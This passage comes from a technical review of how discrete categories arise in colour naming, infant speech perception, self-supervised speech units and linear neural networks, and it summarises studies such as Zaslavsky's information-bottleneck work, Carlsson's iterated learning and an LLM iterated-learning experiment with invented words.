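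A language could be efficient without its categories resembling the optimal ones, so the 2018 study also measured the resemblance. If two speakers with different naming systems independently name the same colour with words $W_1$ and $W_2$, the dissimilarity of the systems is

$$1 - \frac{I(W_1;W_2)}{\max\{I(W_1;W_1'),\, I(W_2;W_2')\}},$$

where $W_1'$ and $W_2'$ come from second speakers of each system. It is 0 for identical systems and 1 when one speaker's word gives no information about the other's.

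The main alternative was an earlier theory by Regier, Kemp and Kay, which measures complexity by the number of major terms. Zaslavsky and colleagues gave it the same percepts and ideal listener as their own model, and called the result RKK+. Its optimal systems always have hard boundaries. The table shows averages over languages not used to estimate how often people need each colour.

| Assumed need for each colour | Theory | Shortfall (bits) | Dissimilarity, all responses | Dissimilarity, commonest name only |
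|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from naming data | Bottleneck | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Inferred from naming data | RKK+ | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Equal for all chips | Bottleneck | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Equal for all chips | RKK+ | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The bottleneck's better match comes almost entirely from its soft boundaries. If we keep only the most common name for each chip, the two theories do about equally well, and RKK+ does slightly better when need is equal. The shortfalls are also hard to compare directly, because inconsistent naming lowers accuracy in both theories but also lowers complexity in the bottleneck, which makes the penalty there smaller. The soft boundaries in the data also come partly from averaging over people. Speakers who each draw a sharp line in a different place would produce the same blurred boundary as speakers who are individually unsure.

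A small shortfall is less impressive than it sounds, because even a language with a single word lies exactly on the optimal curve, with zero complexity and zero accuracy. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore built 39 control systems for each language by shifting its categories sideways along the hue columns of the grid. In 93% of languages the real system had a better trade-off than every shifted version, and in the others it beat most of them. The positions of the boundaries therefore matter, not just their number and rough shape. (The estimate of need came from the naming data, which may have given the unshifted systems some advantage.)

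Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, used a different set of controls. They generated random systems of three to ten categories, each a Gaussian bump in CIELAB around a randomly chosen chip, and kept only those within the complexity range of the survey languages. These random systems all lay close to the optimal curve, with a median shortfall of 0.09 bits, and tended to be more efficient than the real languages, but 38% did not closely resemble any language in the survey. So efficiency rules out many systems, including most of the shifted ones, but it doesn't single out the human ones. The two controls probably gave different results because a bump in CIELAB is compact wherever its centre lies, while a shift along the grid stretches categories in some places and squeezes them in others.

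The survey languages range in complexity from 0.84 to 2.65 bits, compared with 7.41 bits for a separate name for every chip. Their fitted values of $\beta$ average only 1.03. On the optimal curve, another bit of complexity adds $1/\beta$ bits of accuracy, which is 0.97 bits at this average. The model doesn't explain why languages don't have larger vocabularies, which would add almost as much accuracy as complexity. Because $\beta$ is fitted separately to each language, the theory predicts what a vocabulary of a given complexity should look like, but not how complex it should be.

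### How new names appear

As $\beta$ rises from 1, the optimal categories split one after another at definite values of $\beta$, as the centres did in deterministic annealing. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared this sequence with existing languages by placing each language at its fitted $\beta$.

Culina, spoken in Peru and Brazil, falls just after the split that creates a green category. Green isn't the most common name for any chip in Culina, so a map of the most common names omits it, but it appears in the full distribution of responses. Agarabi and Dyimini both have six major categories and fall after the next split, which creates blue. Speakers agree on blue much less in Agarabi than in Dyimini, where it is well established. The model predicts poor agreement on blue for $\beta$ between 1.026 and 1.033, and several languages in that range show it.

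The bottleneck sequence combines two views of how colour vocabularies develop. In Berlin and Kay's account, categories appear in discrete stages. Other researchers have argued that categories emerge gradually in regions where naming was previously inconsistent. In the sequence, the number of categories changes at definite points, but a new category starts with a small share of the responses, and its share grows as $\beta$ rises further.

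The model's order is roughly right, with the clear exception of yellow. The model puts yellow first, followed by black, white and red, but the simplest languages in the survey have categories for black, white and red and no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be reasonably efficient without being optimal. English also departs from the prediction, since its pink category appears later in the model's sequence. The comparison is between languages recorded at one period, so it supports the order of the stages but does not show that any particular language passed through them.

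### What perception and need contribute

The chips are evenly spaced on the grid but not in CIELAB, where they form an irregular solid with yellow sticking out. Colour therefore resembles the uniform source on a line, where the edges of the data determined the best symbols. Yellow appears early in the model, which fits this pattern.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, tested how much the shape of the solid can explain. Gibson and colleagues had found that languages communicate warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and that the objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured. They attributed the extra precision to a greater need to communicate about warm colours. Zaslavsky and colleagues replaced each language's naming system with one that k-means produced from 80 of the chips, using about as many categories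 as the language had terms. The algorithm had only the chips' CIELAB coordinates and no information about need, yet its categories also communicated warm colours more precisely.

How closely the k-means systems matched real languages depended on the assumed need for each colour. When need was estimated from the colours of foreground objects in photographs, precision in the k-means systems correlated with precision in real languages at $r = 0.73$. When need was equal for all colours, the correlation over all 80 chips was not significant, because real languages are precise about light colours and the k-means systems aren't. Excluding the lightest and darkest rows raised it to 0.57. The asymmetry between warm and cool colours is weak evidence for need, since perception alone can produce it.

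Better evidence comes from the relation between need and precision. For a fixed set of names, one can ask which frequencies of colours $p(c)$ would allow the names to carry the most information. The answer satisfies

$$-\log p(c) = S(c) + \text{constant},$$

where $S(c)$ is the average surprisal of the chip once the listener has heard its name. The more often people need a colour, the more precisely they should be able to communicate it. Zaslavsky and colleagues found nearly this relation between real naming systems and the frequencies from the photographs, with a slope close to 1 and a correlation of 0.83. For frequencies derived from the k-means systems, the correlation was only 0.32. Real colour names therefore fit an independent measure of need in a way that the perceptual solid doesn't explain.

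The main bottleneck study inferred the frequencies from the naming data by the same principle and averaged them over languages. This doesn't build in the result, although it looks circular, because the frequencies inferred for an individual language maximise the information between colours and words, which is the complexity that the bottleneck penalises. If all chips are instead assumed to be equally needed, the average shortfall in the table above rises only from 0.18 to 0.24 bits, but the dissimilarity to the optimal system more than doubles, from 0.18 to 0.39. Languages come close to the limit under either assumption, but how well their categories match the optimal ones depends heavily on the assumed frequencies.

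### Learning and communication in neural agents

No speaker sets out to minimise a bottleneck objective, so efficient names need some other cause. Carlsson and colleagues tested a combination of iterated learning, in which each generation learns from examples that the previous one produced, and communication within a generation. Their speakers and listeners were small neural networks with one hidden layer of 25 units. Each generation had one speaker and one listener and went through three phases:

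1. A new speaker learned colour-name pairs from the previous speaker, and a new listener then learned to interpret the new speaker's names.
2. The two played a game in which the speaker named a chip and the listener guessed which chip it was. Both networks adjusted their weights according to a shared reward.
3. The speaker named 300 randomly drawn chips, and these names became the lessons for the next generation.

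The reward for a guess at distance $d$ in CIELAB was $e^{-0.001d^2}$, which is 0.94 for an error of 8 units and 0.41 for an error of 30. Near misses therefore received almost the same reward as exact answers. The draws in the third phase could repeat chips, so on average at least 40% of the grid was missing from the lessons, and the next speaker had to generalise to the missing chips.

The first generation learned from random names. Carlsson and colleagues ran the process 100 times for each vocabulary size from three to ten, and another 100 times with 100 available words. The final systems had a median shortfall of 0.07 bits, and all of them fell within the complexity range of the survey languages, even when the agents had 100 words. They resembled real languages more closely than the random Gaussian systems did.

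Neither process gave this result alone. Learning without communication tended to produce systems that were too simple, and about 6% ended with one word for all colours. Communication without new generations made many systems far more complex than any in the survey. Learning from incomplete examples favours systems with few distinctions, while the communication game rewards fine distinctions, so each limits the other's effect.

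Carlsson and colleagues tested whether the process selects human-like systems from among efficient ones by starting it from 302 of the random systems that were efficient but unlike any real language. The average dissimilarity to the nearest survey language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and the median shortfall fell from 0.09 to 0.07 bits. Efficiency alone could hardly have produced the change, because the initial systems were already more efficient than real languages.

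The same process could also explain the missing yellow. With three terms, most runs produced a system like those in the survey, and a smaller group produced the bottleneck optimum. The human system may therefore be a good solution that learners reach more easily than the best one. It is less clear which details of the process matter. Carlsson and colleagues acknowledge that their agents communicate with little context and don't reason about what the speaker might have meant.

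### Language models with invented words

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked whether large language models have a similar tendency. They first gave 39 models from six families the 330 chips one at a time, usually as three numbers for red, green and blue, and asked for one of 14 English colour names. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally named the chips more like English speakers, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 matched English poorly. Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came closest. Some models that did not reproduce the English categories produced categories like those of languages in the survey.

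A good match could simply reflect English text in the training data. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore ran an iterated-learning experiment with invented words, closely following one that Xu, Dowman and Griffiths ran with people. A model received a list of number triples, each labelled with a word such as "Tovo" or "Feglu", and no indication that the numbers stood for colours. The list had six examples per word, and in the first generation the labels were random. The model then labelled all 330 chips, with its ten most recent answers in view. A random sample of these labelled chips became the next generation's list, and the process continued for up to 13 generations. The vocabularies had two to six words, as in the human experiment, or 14.

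The model's weights never changed, and the models did not communicate. Under certain conditions, a chain of this kind among identical Bayesian learners converges to their prior expectations about languages. The experiment can therefore show which systems a model tends towards when the examples do not determine the answer.

The four models in the main experiment were Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. All four moved from random labels towards the optimal curve, mostly within about four generations. Only Gemini ended with systems spread over the complexity range of human languages. The other three moved to the simple end, most of them immediately when there were 14 words. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that the difference may come from how well each model learns from a long prompt, since the 14-word condition required 84 examples.

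Smaller models did worse still. Of 20 chains run with four models of three to seven billion parameters, 19 ended with one word for all colours and the other ended with two. Carlsson and colleagues found the same failure in neural agents that learned without communicating. A single word is trivially efficient and very easy to pass on, so closeness to the curve is not enough without a realistic level of complexity.

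Two controls support the result for Gemini. Shifting the categories of its final systems along the hue columns made them significantly less efficient and less like human languages, whereas the evidence for the other models was less conclusive. With 14 words, Gemini also did better than a simple program that gave each chip the label of the example closest to it in red, green and blue values. The three other models matched human languages and optimal systems less well than this program.

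Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the better models have a human-like bias towards efficiency and do more than repeat patterns in their training data. The invented words rule out copying of English names, but a model may still recognise the triples as colours and use what it has learned about them. Even the best models did much worse on the English naming test when it used CIELAB coordinates, which reflect human perception better than red, green and blue codes. This suggests that familiarity with those codes plays a part. Gemini's systems may also not have finished changing. Many chains from all four models first became more complex and then moved slowly down the curve, so more than 13 generations might have produced simpler systems.

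Another test used circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke, with eight values of each. Gemini had trouble when the circles were described as pairs of numbers, but when it received images, its four categories became more compact over the generations. Imel and Zaslavsky did not measure the efficiency of these categories. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

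### Convexity and ease of learning

Another explanation of colour names concerns the shape of individual categories. A category is convex if every colour between two of its members also belongs to it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, argue that human colour terms are convex because convex categories are easier to learn. To measure a category's convexity, they take the smallest convex region that contains it, its convex hull, and calculate the share of colour chips in that region that belong to the category. Neural networks that learned artificial colour systems were more accurate on unseen colours when the systems were more convex. Human adults and baboons also find convex rules easier to learn than non-convex ones.

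This account needs neither a listener nor a penalty on bits, and it explains why a colour word doesn't cover scattered patches of the grid. But it allows many different systems. Carlsson and colleagues constructed systems that cut the grid into vertical strips by hue, ignoring lightness. These were slightly more convex than human systems and no harder for a network to learn, but they were less efficient and did not look human. The random Gaussian systems were also highly convex and learnable. Convexity may therefore be necessary for a human-like system but isn't sufficient. The two explanations are compatible, because ease of learning is one of the two pressures in the model with generations.

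Communication can make categories less convex. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained agents on people's colour names and then had them play a game in which the listener picked the target chip out of three. With one speaker and one listener, average convexity fell from 0.60 to 0.24, although the listener chose correctly 94% of the time. A word only has to separate the target from two other chips, so a pair of agents can succeed with categories that would look odd to anyone else.

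When the speaker played with 30 listeners in turn, convexity was 0.31, perhaps because private conventions are harder to maintain with many partners. It rose to 0.37 when the agents had also seen extra examples of rare colour terms during the first stage. Convexity was 0.32 for people playing the same kind of game. Human colour words are therefore far from perfectly convex when people choose them to fit a context, and more convexity doesn't always mean a closer match to human use.

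### Why signals become discrete

In all of these models, the words are discrete from the start. The bottleneck determines how many words are useful, and the agents settle which colours each word covers, but none of the models allows a continuous signal. People could use one, for instance by gradually raising the pitch of their voice as a colour becomes lighter.

*Discretisation and continuity*, a simulation study, removes this restriction. Two agents learn a shared signalling system by reinforcement learning. Both the signals and the meanings are continuous, but discrete signals still emerge. The study identifies two causes that don't depend on any division in the meanings. One is premature convergence, in which the agents settle on a convention before they have found the best one. For example, a speaker might use one signal for a whole range of meanings. Once the listener expects this, the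 speaker may only cause confusion by trying a finer distinction alone.

The other cause is a mismatch in shape between the space of signals and the space of meanings. Hues form a circle, while pitch varies along a line. If similar hues had similar pitches all the way round the circle, some pair of opposite hues would have to share a pitch. To give every hue its own pitch, the speaker has to break the circle somewhere, and at the break two almost identical hues get very different signals. This creates a boundary where there is none in perception or need.

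A mismatch of this kind guarantees at least one break but doesn't by itself produce a vocabulary of six or eleven colour words. Premature convergence could produce more categories, but the resulting code would be worse than others available to the agents. In the bottleneck account, by contrast, a few categories are the best possible code under a limit on complexity. The near-optimal trade-offs of real languages favour the bottleneck as an account of which colours share a name. They are weaker evidence about why people use separate names at all, because every system in the comparison already had them.

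## Speech sounds: clusters that overlap

Unlike colour chips, which fill their grid evenly, speech sounds form clusters. Utterances of the consonant *b* vary, but along some acoustic dimensions most of them are more like one another than like a *p*. One such dimension is voice onset time, the interval between the release of the consonant and the start of voicing. An infant who kept track of how often each value occurs might find two clusters, like those on the line, and treat them as two consonants. Psychologists call this distributional learning.

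The idea is attractive because infants adapt to the sounds of their language before word meanings could teach them those sounds. By the end of the first year, they discriminate speech sounds much as the adults around them do. Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish a language's words, as *b* and *p* distinguish "bear" from "pear", so a child could in principle learn them from differences in meaning. But as of 2002, researchers had found no sign that infants distinguish such similar words before 17 months.

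### Two peaks or one

Maye, Werker and Gerken (2002), in *Infant sensitivity to distributional information can affect phonetic discrimination*, tested distributional learning in 48 infants aged about six or eight months. They made a series of eight syllables that changed gradually from "da" to "ta". The *t* was pronounced as in "stop", without the puff of air that English speakers put at the start of "top", and English-speaking adults find it somewhat hard to tell from *d*. Each infant heard the whole series for 2.3 minutes, mixed with unrelated syllables. Half the infants heard syllables near the two ends most often, so the frequency distribution had two peaks, while the other half heard the middle syllables most often, so it had one.

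In the test, the infants looked at a checkerboard while they heard either one syllable repeated or the two end syllables in alternation. An infant who looks longer during one kind of trial must hear some difference between the end syllables. The infants who had heard the two-peaked distribution looked for an average of 6.3 seconds during repetition and 5.6 seconds during alternation, a significant difference. The other infants averaged 4.9 seconds during both. The two groups had heard each test syllable equally often, so familiarity with particular sounds can't explain the result.

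Maye and colleagues concluded that only the infants who heard a distribution with two peaks told the sounds apart. However, a significant effect in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. The direct test of that difference gave $p = 0.063$, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Earlier work had shown that infants of this age can discriminate these two sounds without any training, so the two peaks preserved an existing distinction and the single peak apparently weakened it. A follow-up from the same group, *Statistical cues facilitate infants' discrimination of difficult phonetic contrasts*, acknowledges that the 2002 experiment supported only this half of the hypothesis. *Fast phonetic learning occurs already in 2-to-3-month old infants* (Wanrooij, Boersma and van Zuijen, 2014) reported distributional learning at an even younger age, based on brain responses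 in Dutch infants after 12 minutes of exposure to vowels whose distribution had one or two peaks.

### When the peaks merge

Experimenters can choose where the peaks fall, but in natural speech, differences between speakers can merge them. Suppose that in each person's speech two consonants lie three standard deviations apart on some acoustic dimension. The distribution of sounds then has two clear peaks, and a cut halfway between them misclassifies 7% of the sounds. Now suppose that the midpoint between the consonants also varies from speaker to speaker, with a standard deviation twice that of each consonant within one speaker. Pooling all the speakers multiplies the spread of each consonant by $\sqrt{1+4} = 2.24$, so the consonants are now only 1.3 standard deviations apart. This is below the threshold of two for separate peaks, so the pooled sounds form a single peak, and the best cut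 misclassifies 25% of them.

A mixture model could still recover two components from that heap if it assumed the right shapes and had enough data. An infant doesn't know the shapes or how many phonemes there are, and speech has no marks where one sound ends and the next begins.

Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, therefore trained a distributional learning algorithm on realistic, unsegmented speech to reproduce a well-known difference between infants. Between about 7 and 11 months, infants who hear American English get better at distinguishing the first sounds of "rock" and "lock", while infants who hear Japanese get worse. The algorithm reproduced this difference, but the units it learned were too brief and acoustically too fine-grained to be phonemes or any other phonetic category.

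So a learner can discriminate sounds as infants do without having the categories that this ability seemed to reveal. Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues argue in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* (2021) that there is little direct evidence of such categories in infancy. They propose that infants first learn a perceptual space suited to speech, without yet dividing it into categories. The looking times of Maye's infants also fit this account, since a single peak might make "da" and "ta" sound more alike without putting them in one category.

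Support for the model is still limited. Matusevych and colleagues (2023) knew of no other model that learned from unsegmented speech and correctly predicted differences between languages, and they called for tests on other contrasts and languages. The amount of speech and the mix of speakers in the original simulations also differed from what a typical infant hears. *Input matters in the modeling of early phonetic learning* found that the outcome depends on such properties, though more plausible input improved the fit to infants. Overlap also does not rule out learning the contrasts themselves. Hitczenko and Feldman (2022) report that natural speech contains the signal an infant would need to do so.

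### Speech units from hidden audio

Engineers who want discrete units from recordings first train a network to transform the sounds and only then look for clusters. The training is self-supervised, which means that the network learns by predicting parts of a recording from the rest, without transcripts. HuBERT, a widely used network of this kind, works as follows:

1. Describe each short frame of audio by simple acoustic features and sort the frames with k-means. Every frame now has a cluster number $z_t$.
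2. Hide stretches of the audio and train a transformer to predict the cluster numbers of the hidden frames from the surrounding sound. If $M$ is the set of hidden frames and $\tilde x$ is the audio that remains, the network minimises $-\sum_{t\in M}\log p(z_t\,|\,\tilde x)$.
3. Take the vectors from an inner layer, cluster them, and train a new network to predict the new numbers.
4. After the last round, cluster an inner layer once more. These cluster numbers are the speech units.

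A language model can then learn from strings of unit numbers as it would from text.

Each round improved the units. Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux (2022), in *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?*, evaluated them with the ABX test. The test takes a recording of "aba", a recording of "apa" and a third recording of one of them, and checks whether the third is closer to the one it matches. When the third recording came from a different speaker, the error rate on clear speech was 33.4% for clusters of simple acoustic features, 8.8% for clusters from the first network and 7.0% for clusters from the second. The acoustic clusters probably did worse because they group sounds by acoustic resemblance, which includes the voice. To predict hidden sound, the network also has to use regularities in the order of sounds, which different speakers share.

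In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) followed this process during training. They saved copies of a HuBERT network between 100 and 650,000 updates and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on every layer of each copy. The table gives the best layer's approximate F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

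| Property | After 100 updates | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries between phonemes | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 |
| Whether pitch is high or low for the speaker | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Which syllable carries the stress | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Which of 38 phonemes | 0.18 | 0.76 |

An almost untrained network is enough to find most phoneme boundaries, because the sound itself changes there. Speech therefore does have natural divisions in time. Which phoneme lies between two boundaries is much harder to read from the sound, and the network builds up this information during training. (Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, since a guess among 38 phonemes starts from a lower level than a guess between high and low pitch.)

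The new cluster numbers also changed where the network stores phoneme identity. Probes read it best from layer 5 in the network trained on the first set of numbers, and from layer 9 in a second network trained from scratch on the new ones. Both networks had the same training objective and 250,000 updates, so Tanibata and colleagues attribute the change to the new numbers. They trained each model only once, on English read aloud. Their probes show that phoneme identity can be read from the vectors, which stay continuous until k-means divides them, but not that the vectors fall into separate groups.

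### Units or continuous vectors

By the data-processing inequality, the units cannot contain more information about words than the vectors they come from. A language model that used all the information in its input would therefore do at least as well with the vectors. In 2022, however, Nguyen and colleagues found that language models did better with the units.

Their vectors came from another self-supervised encoder, which produced one every hundredth of a second, and k-means sorted them into 50 units. They trained transformers on 960 hours of English audiobooks to fill in hidden stretches. The input and the target could each be units or vectors. The word test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a real word such as "brick" than to a non-word such as "blick". The grammar test did the same for pairs such as "he loves it" and "he love it". Guessing gives 50% on both. For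 each combination, the table shows the version with the best word score.

| Input | Target | Words | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Units | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Units | Vectors | 74.2% | 55.8% |
| Vectors from the target's layer | Units | 60.4% | 53.2% |
| Vectors from an earlier layer | Units | 77.2% | 55.3% |
| Vectors from the target's layer | Vectors | 60.6% | 53.3% |
| Vectors from an earlier layer | Vectors | 67.8% | 53.6% |

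Much of the trouble with continuous input came from taking the input and target from the same layer, which made hidden stretches too easy to fill in and led the model to overfit. When the input came from an earlier layer and the targets were still units, the model nearly matched the best word score. Models without any units learned something about words but scored much lower.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the advantage of discrete units to the information that k-means discards. A classifier they trained to recognise which of 40 people was speaking was right 99.6% of the time with HuBERT's continuous vectors, 68.4% with 500 units, and 38.0% with 50 units. The units also lost some phonetic detail, with an average ABX error of 7.7% for 500 units, compared with 4.2% for the vectors. The language model evidently benefited more from the loss of speaker information than it suffered from the loss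 of phonetic detail. A model with unlimited data and capacity could learn to ignore the speaker, so the units help by making learning easier rather than by providing more information.

If this explanation is right, word accuracy should be low with both very few and very many units. With HuBERT units, it was 62.9% for 20 units, which is fewer than the number of English phonemes. It rose to 83.1% for 500 and fell slightly to 81.6% for 2,000. Accuracy with true phoneme labels was 92.2%, well above that of even the best HuBERT units.

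The form of the models' predictions may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose a hidden sound is equally likely to be *b* or *p*. A model that predicts units can give each a probability of one half, but a model trained to minimise squared error has to predict a single vector, and the best prediction lies between the two sounds. A model trained with a contrastive objective, to pick the true vector out of a set of candidates, avoids this problem but reached only 65.5% on words, so the problem can't account for the whole gap. The advantage of units didn't extend to meaning. On a test that compared the models with human judgements of how similar two words are, every model did poorly, and those with some continuous vectors often did slightly better.

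Later work shows that a network can learn to disregard the speaker without discrete targets. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, compared HuBERT with data2vec, a similar network that learns to predict continuous vectors for the hidden frames. They clustered layer 10 of each network into 2,000 units and compared the unit sequences for different people reading the same sentence. The sequences differed by 56% for HuBERT and 40% for data2vec.

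Discrete targets seem to make the space easier to cluster. With 100 units, the match between data2vec's units and phonemes dropped sharply in its last layers, while HuBERT's kept improving. Onda and colleagues note that data2vec's continuous vectors support better speech recognition than HuBERT's, so the linguistic information is present but does not form a small number of compact clusters. This comparison is between encoders and does not show how well a language model would do with data2vec's vectors in place of units.

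### More units than phonemes

Speech language models now usually start from a model already trained on text. In *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025) trained 51 speech models from text models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They varied the speech encoder, the recordings used for k-means and the number of units. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood per unit, which is lower when the model predicts the next unit better. The table shows results for WavLM, the encoder that did best. The last column gives the score of a model that assigns every unit the same probability, which is $\ln k$ for $k$ units.

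| Units | 135 million | 360 million | 1.7 billion | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.15 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 4.83 |
| 500 | 2.05 | 2.21 | 1.83 | 6.21 |
| 1,000 | 2.19 | 2.39 | 1.94 | 6.91 |
| 2,500 | 4.01 | 2.67 | out of memory | 7.82 |
| 5,000 | 4.21 | 2.93 | out of memory | 8.52 |

Labrak and colleagues conclude that up to 1,000 units work best, but scores for different numbers of units are not on the same scale. If we split each of 125 units into 40 at random, we get 5,000 units and lose no information, yet the score rises by $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$ because no model can predict the random part. This would raise the score from 2.15 to 5.84, but the smallest model scored only 4.21 with 5,000 units. The higher score therefore doesn't prove that the finer units are worse for modelling speech.

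Comparisons along a row are safer. The largest model did best in every setting where it was tested, although the middle one was slightly worse than the smallest at 500 and 1,000 units. At 2,500 units, the smallest model's score jumped to 4.01, while the middle one's rose only to 2.67. The jump therefore reflects the small model at least as much as the number of units. Training also lasted only 300 steps.

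Labrak and colleagues aligned the units and phonemes with the same recordings and calculated how often each unit coincided with each phoneme. Most units coincided mainly with one phoneme, particularly for certain vowels, for consonants such as *s*, *f* and *m*, and for silence. Similar-sounding phonemes tended to share units. The paper shows these matches in heat maps but doesn't give a single number for their strength. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their units. With 50 units, most phonemes had a clear counterpart, but a few, such as the *ch* sound, were scattered across units. With 500, several units typically corresponded to the same phoneme.

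Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues had found only a moderate match using codebooks trained inside a network (*Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, 2021). The best number of codes also depended on the measure. In a model that learned from spoken descriptions of images, small codebooks scored best on a test with three-phoneme snippets, while the largest scored best on measures based on whole utterances.

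Units do not need to match phonemes exactly to predict words. If a set of categories is sufficient, any finer set is too, so using several units for each phoneme takes extra bits but loses no information. But units that merge two phonemes can make two words identical, which is why 20 units did so badly.

### The loss of pitch, rhythm and emotion

Prosody is the melody, loudness and rhythm of speech. It can change what a speaker conveys without changing the words, so a code designed for words has little need to preserve it. Engineers sometimes remove rhythm deliberately. Each unit lasts about a fiftieth of a second, so a long vowel often produces a run of identical units, and engineers commonly collapse each run into one, which removes the vowel's duration. The 2025 benchmark by Onda and colleagues therefore tested pitch and loudness but not duration.

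They raised the pitch of a single word by 15%, or made it louder, left the rest of the recording unchanged, and counted how many of the word's units changed. In HuBERT's last layer, the higher pitch changed about 6% of the word's units with a codebook of 100 and 13% with a codebook of 2,000. When different people read the same sentence, 44% and 71% of the units differed, respectively. These figures are only roughly comparable because speakers also differ in pronunciation, but they suggest that the units are far less sensitive to emphasis than to the speaker, even though emphasis is part of the message.

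The units respond mainly to emphasis relative to the surrounding words. Raising one word changed more of its units than raising the whole sentence by the same amount. Making the whole sentence louder had almost no effect in three of the four encoders, probably because these networks normalise the volume of their input. Ignoring overall volume loses little, since listeners usually care about which word was stressed rather than the speaker's distance from the microphone.

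Making units more sensitive to prosody often also makes them more sensitive to the speaker. When k-means learned its clusters from emotional speech instead of neutral reading, the effect of raised pitch on 100 units from HuBERT's layer 10 grew from 5.9% to 7.1%, but the difference between speakers also grew, from 41% to 47%. Some methods avoid this. Pitch and loudness change more slowly than phonemes, and averaging HuBERT's vectors over about a fifth of a second before clustering them into 2,000 units increased the response to prosody and reduced the response to the speaker. With 2,000 units at layer 10, emotion2vec, an encoder trained partly on emotional speech, also responded more to prosody and less to the speaker than HuBERT did. Onda and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a changed unit does not prove that anyone could recover the pitch from it.

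Onda, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Phonological Tokenizer*, tested directly whether emotion can be recovered, and tried to make the units keep it. They began with 2,000 k-means units from WavLM and then adjusted the encoder and the cluster centres together to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{transcription}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{resynthesis}}.$$

The first term penalises errors in transcribing the words from the units, and the second errors in rebuilding the sound. A separate network supplied the speaker's voice when the sound was rebuilt, so the units did not need to encode it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adjustment used only 44 hours of speech. Onda and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the finished units. The emotion test used the same sentences spoken with different emotions, so the classifiers could not infer the emotion from the words.

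| Units | Word errors, clear speech | Emotion recognised | Speaker recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means | 4.3% | 41.7% | 27.7% |
| Adjusted for transcription only | 4.0% | 41.7% | 20.6% |
| Adjusted for resynthesis only | 10.4% | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| Adjusted for both | 4.6% | 51.7% | 29.5% |

The plain units are nearly as good for transcription as units adjusted only for that task, but they miss emotional information that another set of 2,000 units can carry. Both sets use 548 bits per second, so the bit rate doesn't explain the loss. When units were adjusted for both transcription and sound, word errors rose only slightly on clear speech, but from 7.1% to 8.5% on harder recordings. Adjusting for sound alone didn't help with emotion, even though emotion is part of the sound. Onda and colleagues suggest that pitch and voice are harder to separate in that case.

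In one of their own tests, however, the plain units did better than the adjusted ones. They trained language models on the units and used a benchmark called SALMon to test whether the models assign higher probability to recordings in which the emotion stays consistent. The model with plain units scored 80.5%, and the model with adjusted units scored 67.5%. The plain units also did best on the same test for speakers, at 86.0%, although a classifier could rarely identify a speaker from them. They may retain enough information to show that the emotion or speaker has changed, but too little to identify which emotion or speaker it was. Units can therefore be almost sufficient for predicting words and still lose much of the information needed to predict emotion, and how much they lose depends on whether the task is to detect a change of emotion or to name the emotion.

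## How categories form in a network during training

Probes showed phoneme identity building up during HuBERT's training, but the network is too complicated to show why some distinctions emerge before others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) wanted to explain why children generally learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before narrow ones. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, they solved the whole course of learning exactly for a much simpler network.

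### Broad distinctions before narrow ones

The example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Seven properties are enough to show how the theory works. All four items grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

The network receives an item $x$ and predicts its properties through one hidden layer, $\hat y = W^2W^1x$. The network is linear because each layer only multiplies and adds. Every item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes a canary more like a salmon than like an oak. The weights start close to zero, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the squared error.

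With small steps, learning depends only on the matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$ of correlations between items and properties. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha T}.$$

In each mode, $v^\alpha$ places the items along one dimension, $u^\alpha$ lists the properties that go with that dimension, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures its strength. One mode covers what all four items share. The next separates animals from plants. Of the last two, one separates canary from salmon and the other separates oak from rose.

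The singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, and it shares two with the other member of its kingdom and one with each item in the other kingdom. The squared singular value is $3+2-1-1 = 3$ for animals against plants, but only $3-2 = 1$ for canary against salmon. These values omit a common factor, which only changes the unit of time. In this world, the broad distinction has the larger singular value whenever two animals share more properties than an animal and a plant do.

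During training, the strength $a_\alpha$ of each mode grows from a small initial value $a_\alpha^0$ towards $s_\alpha$:

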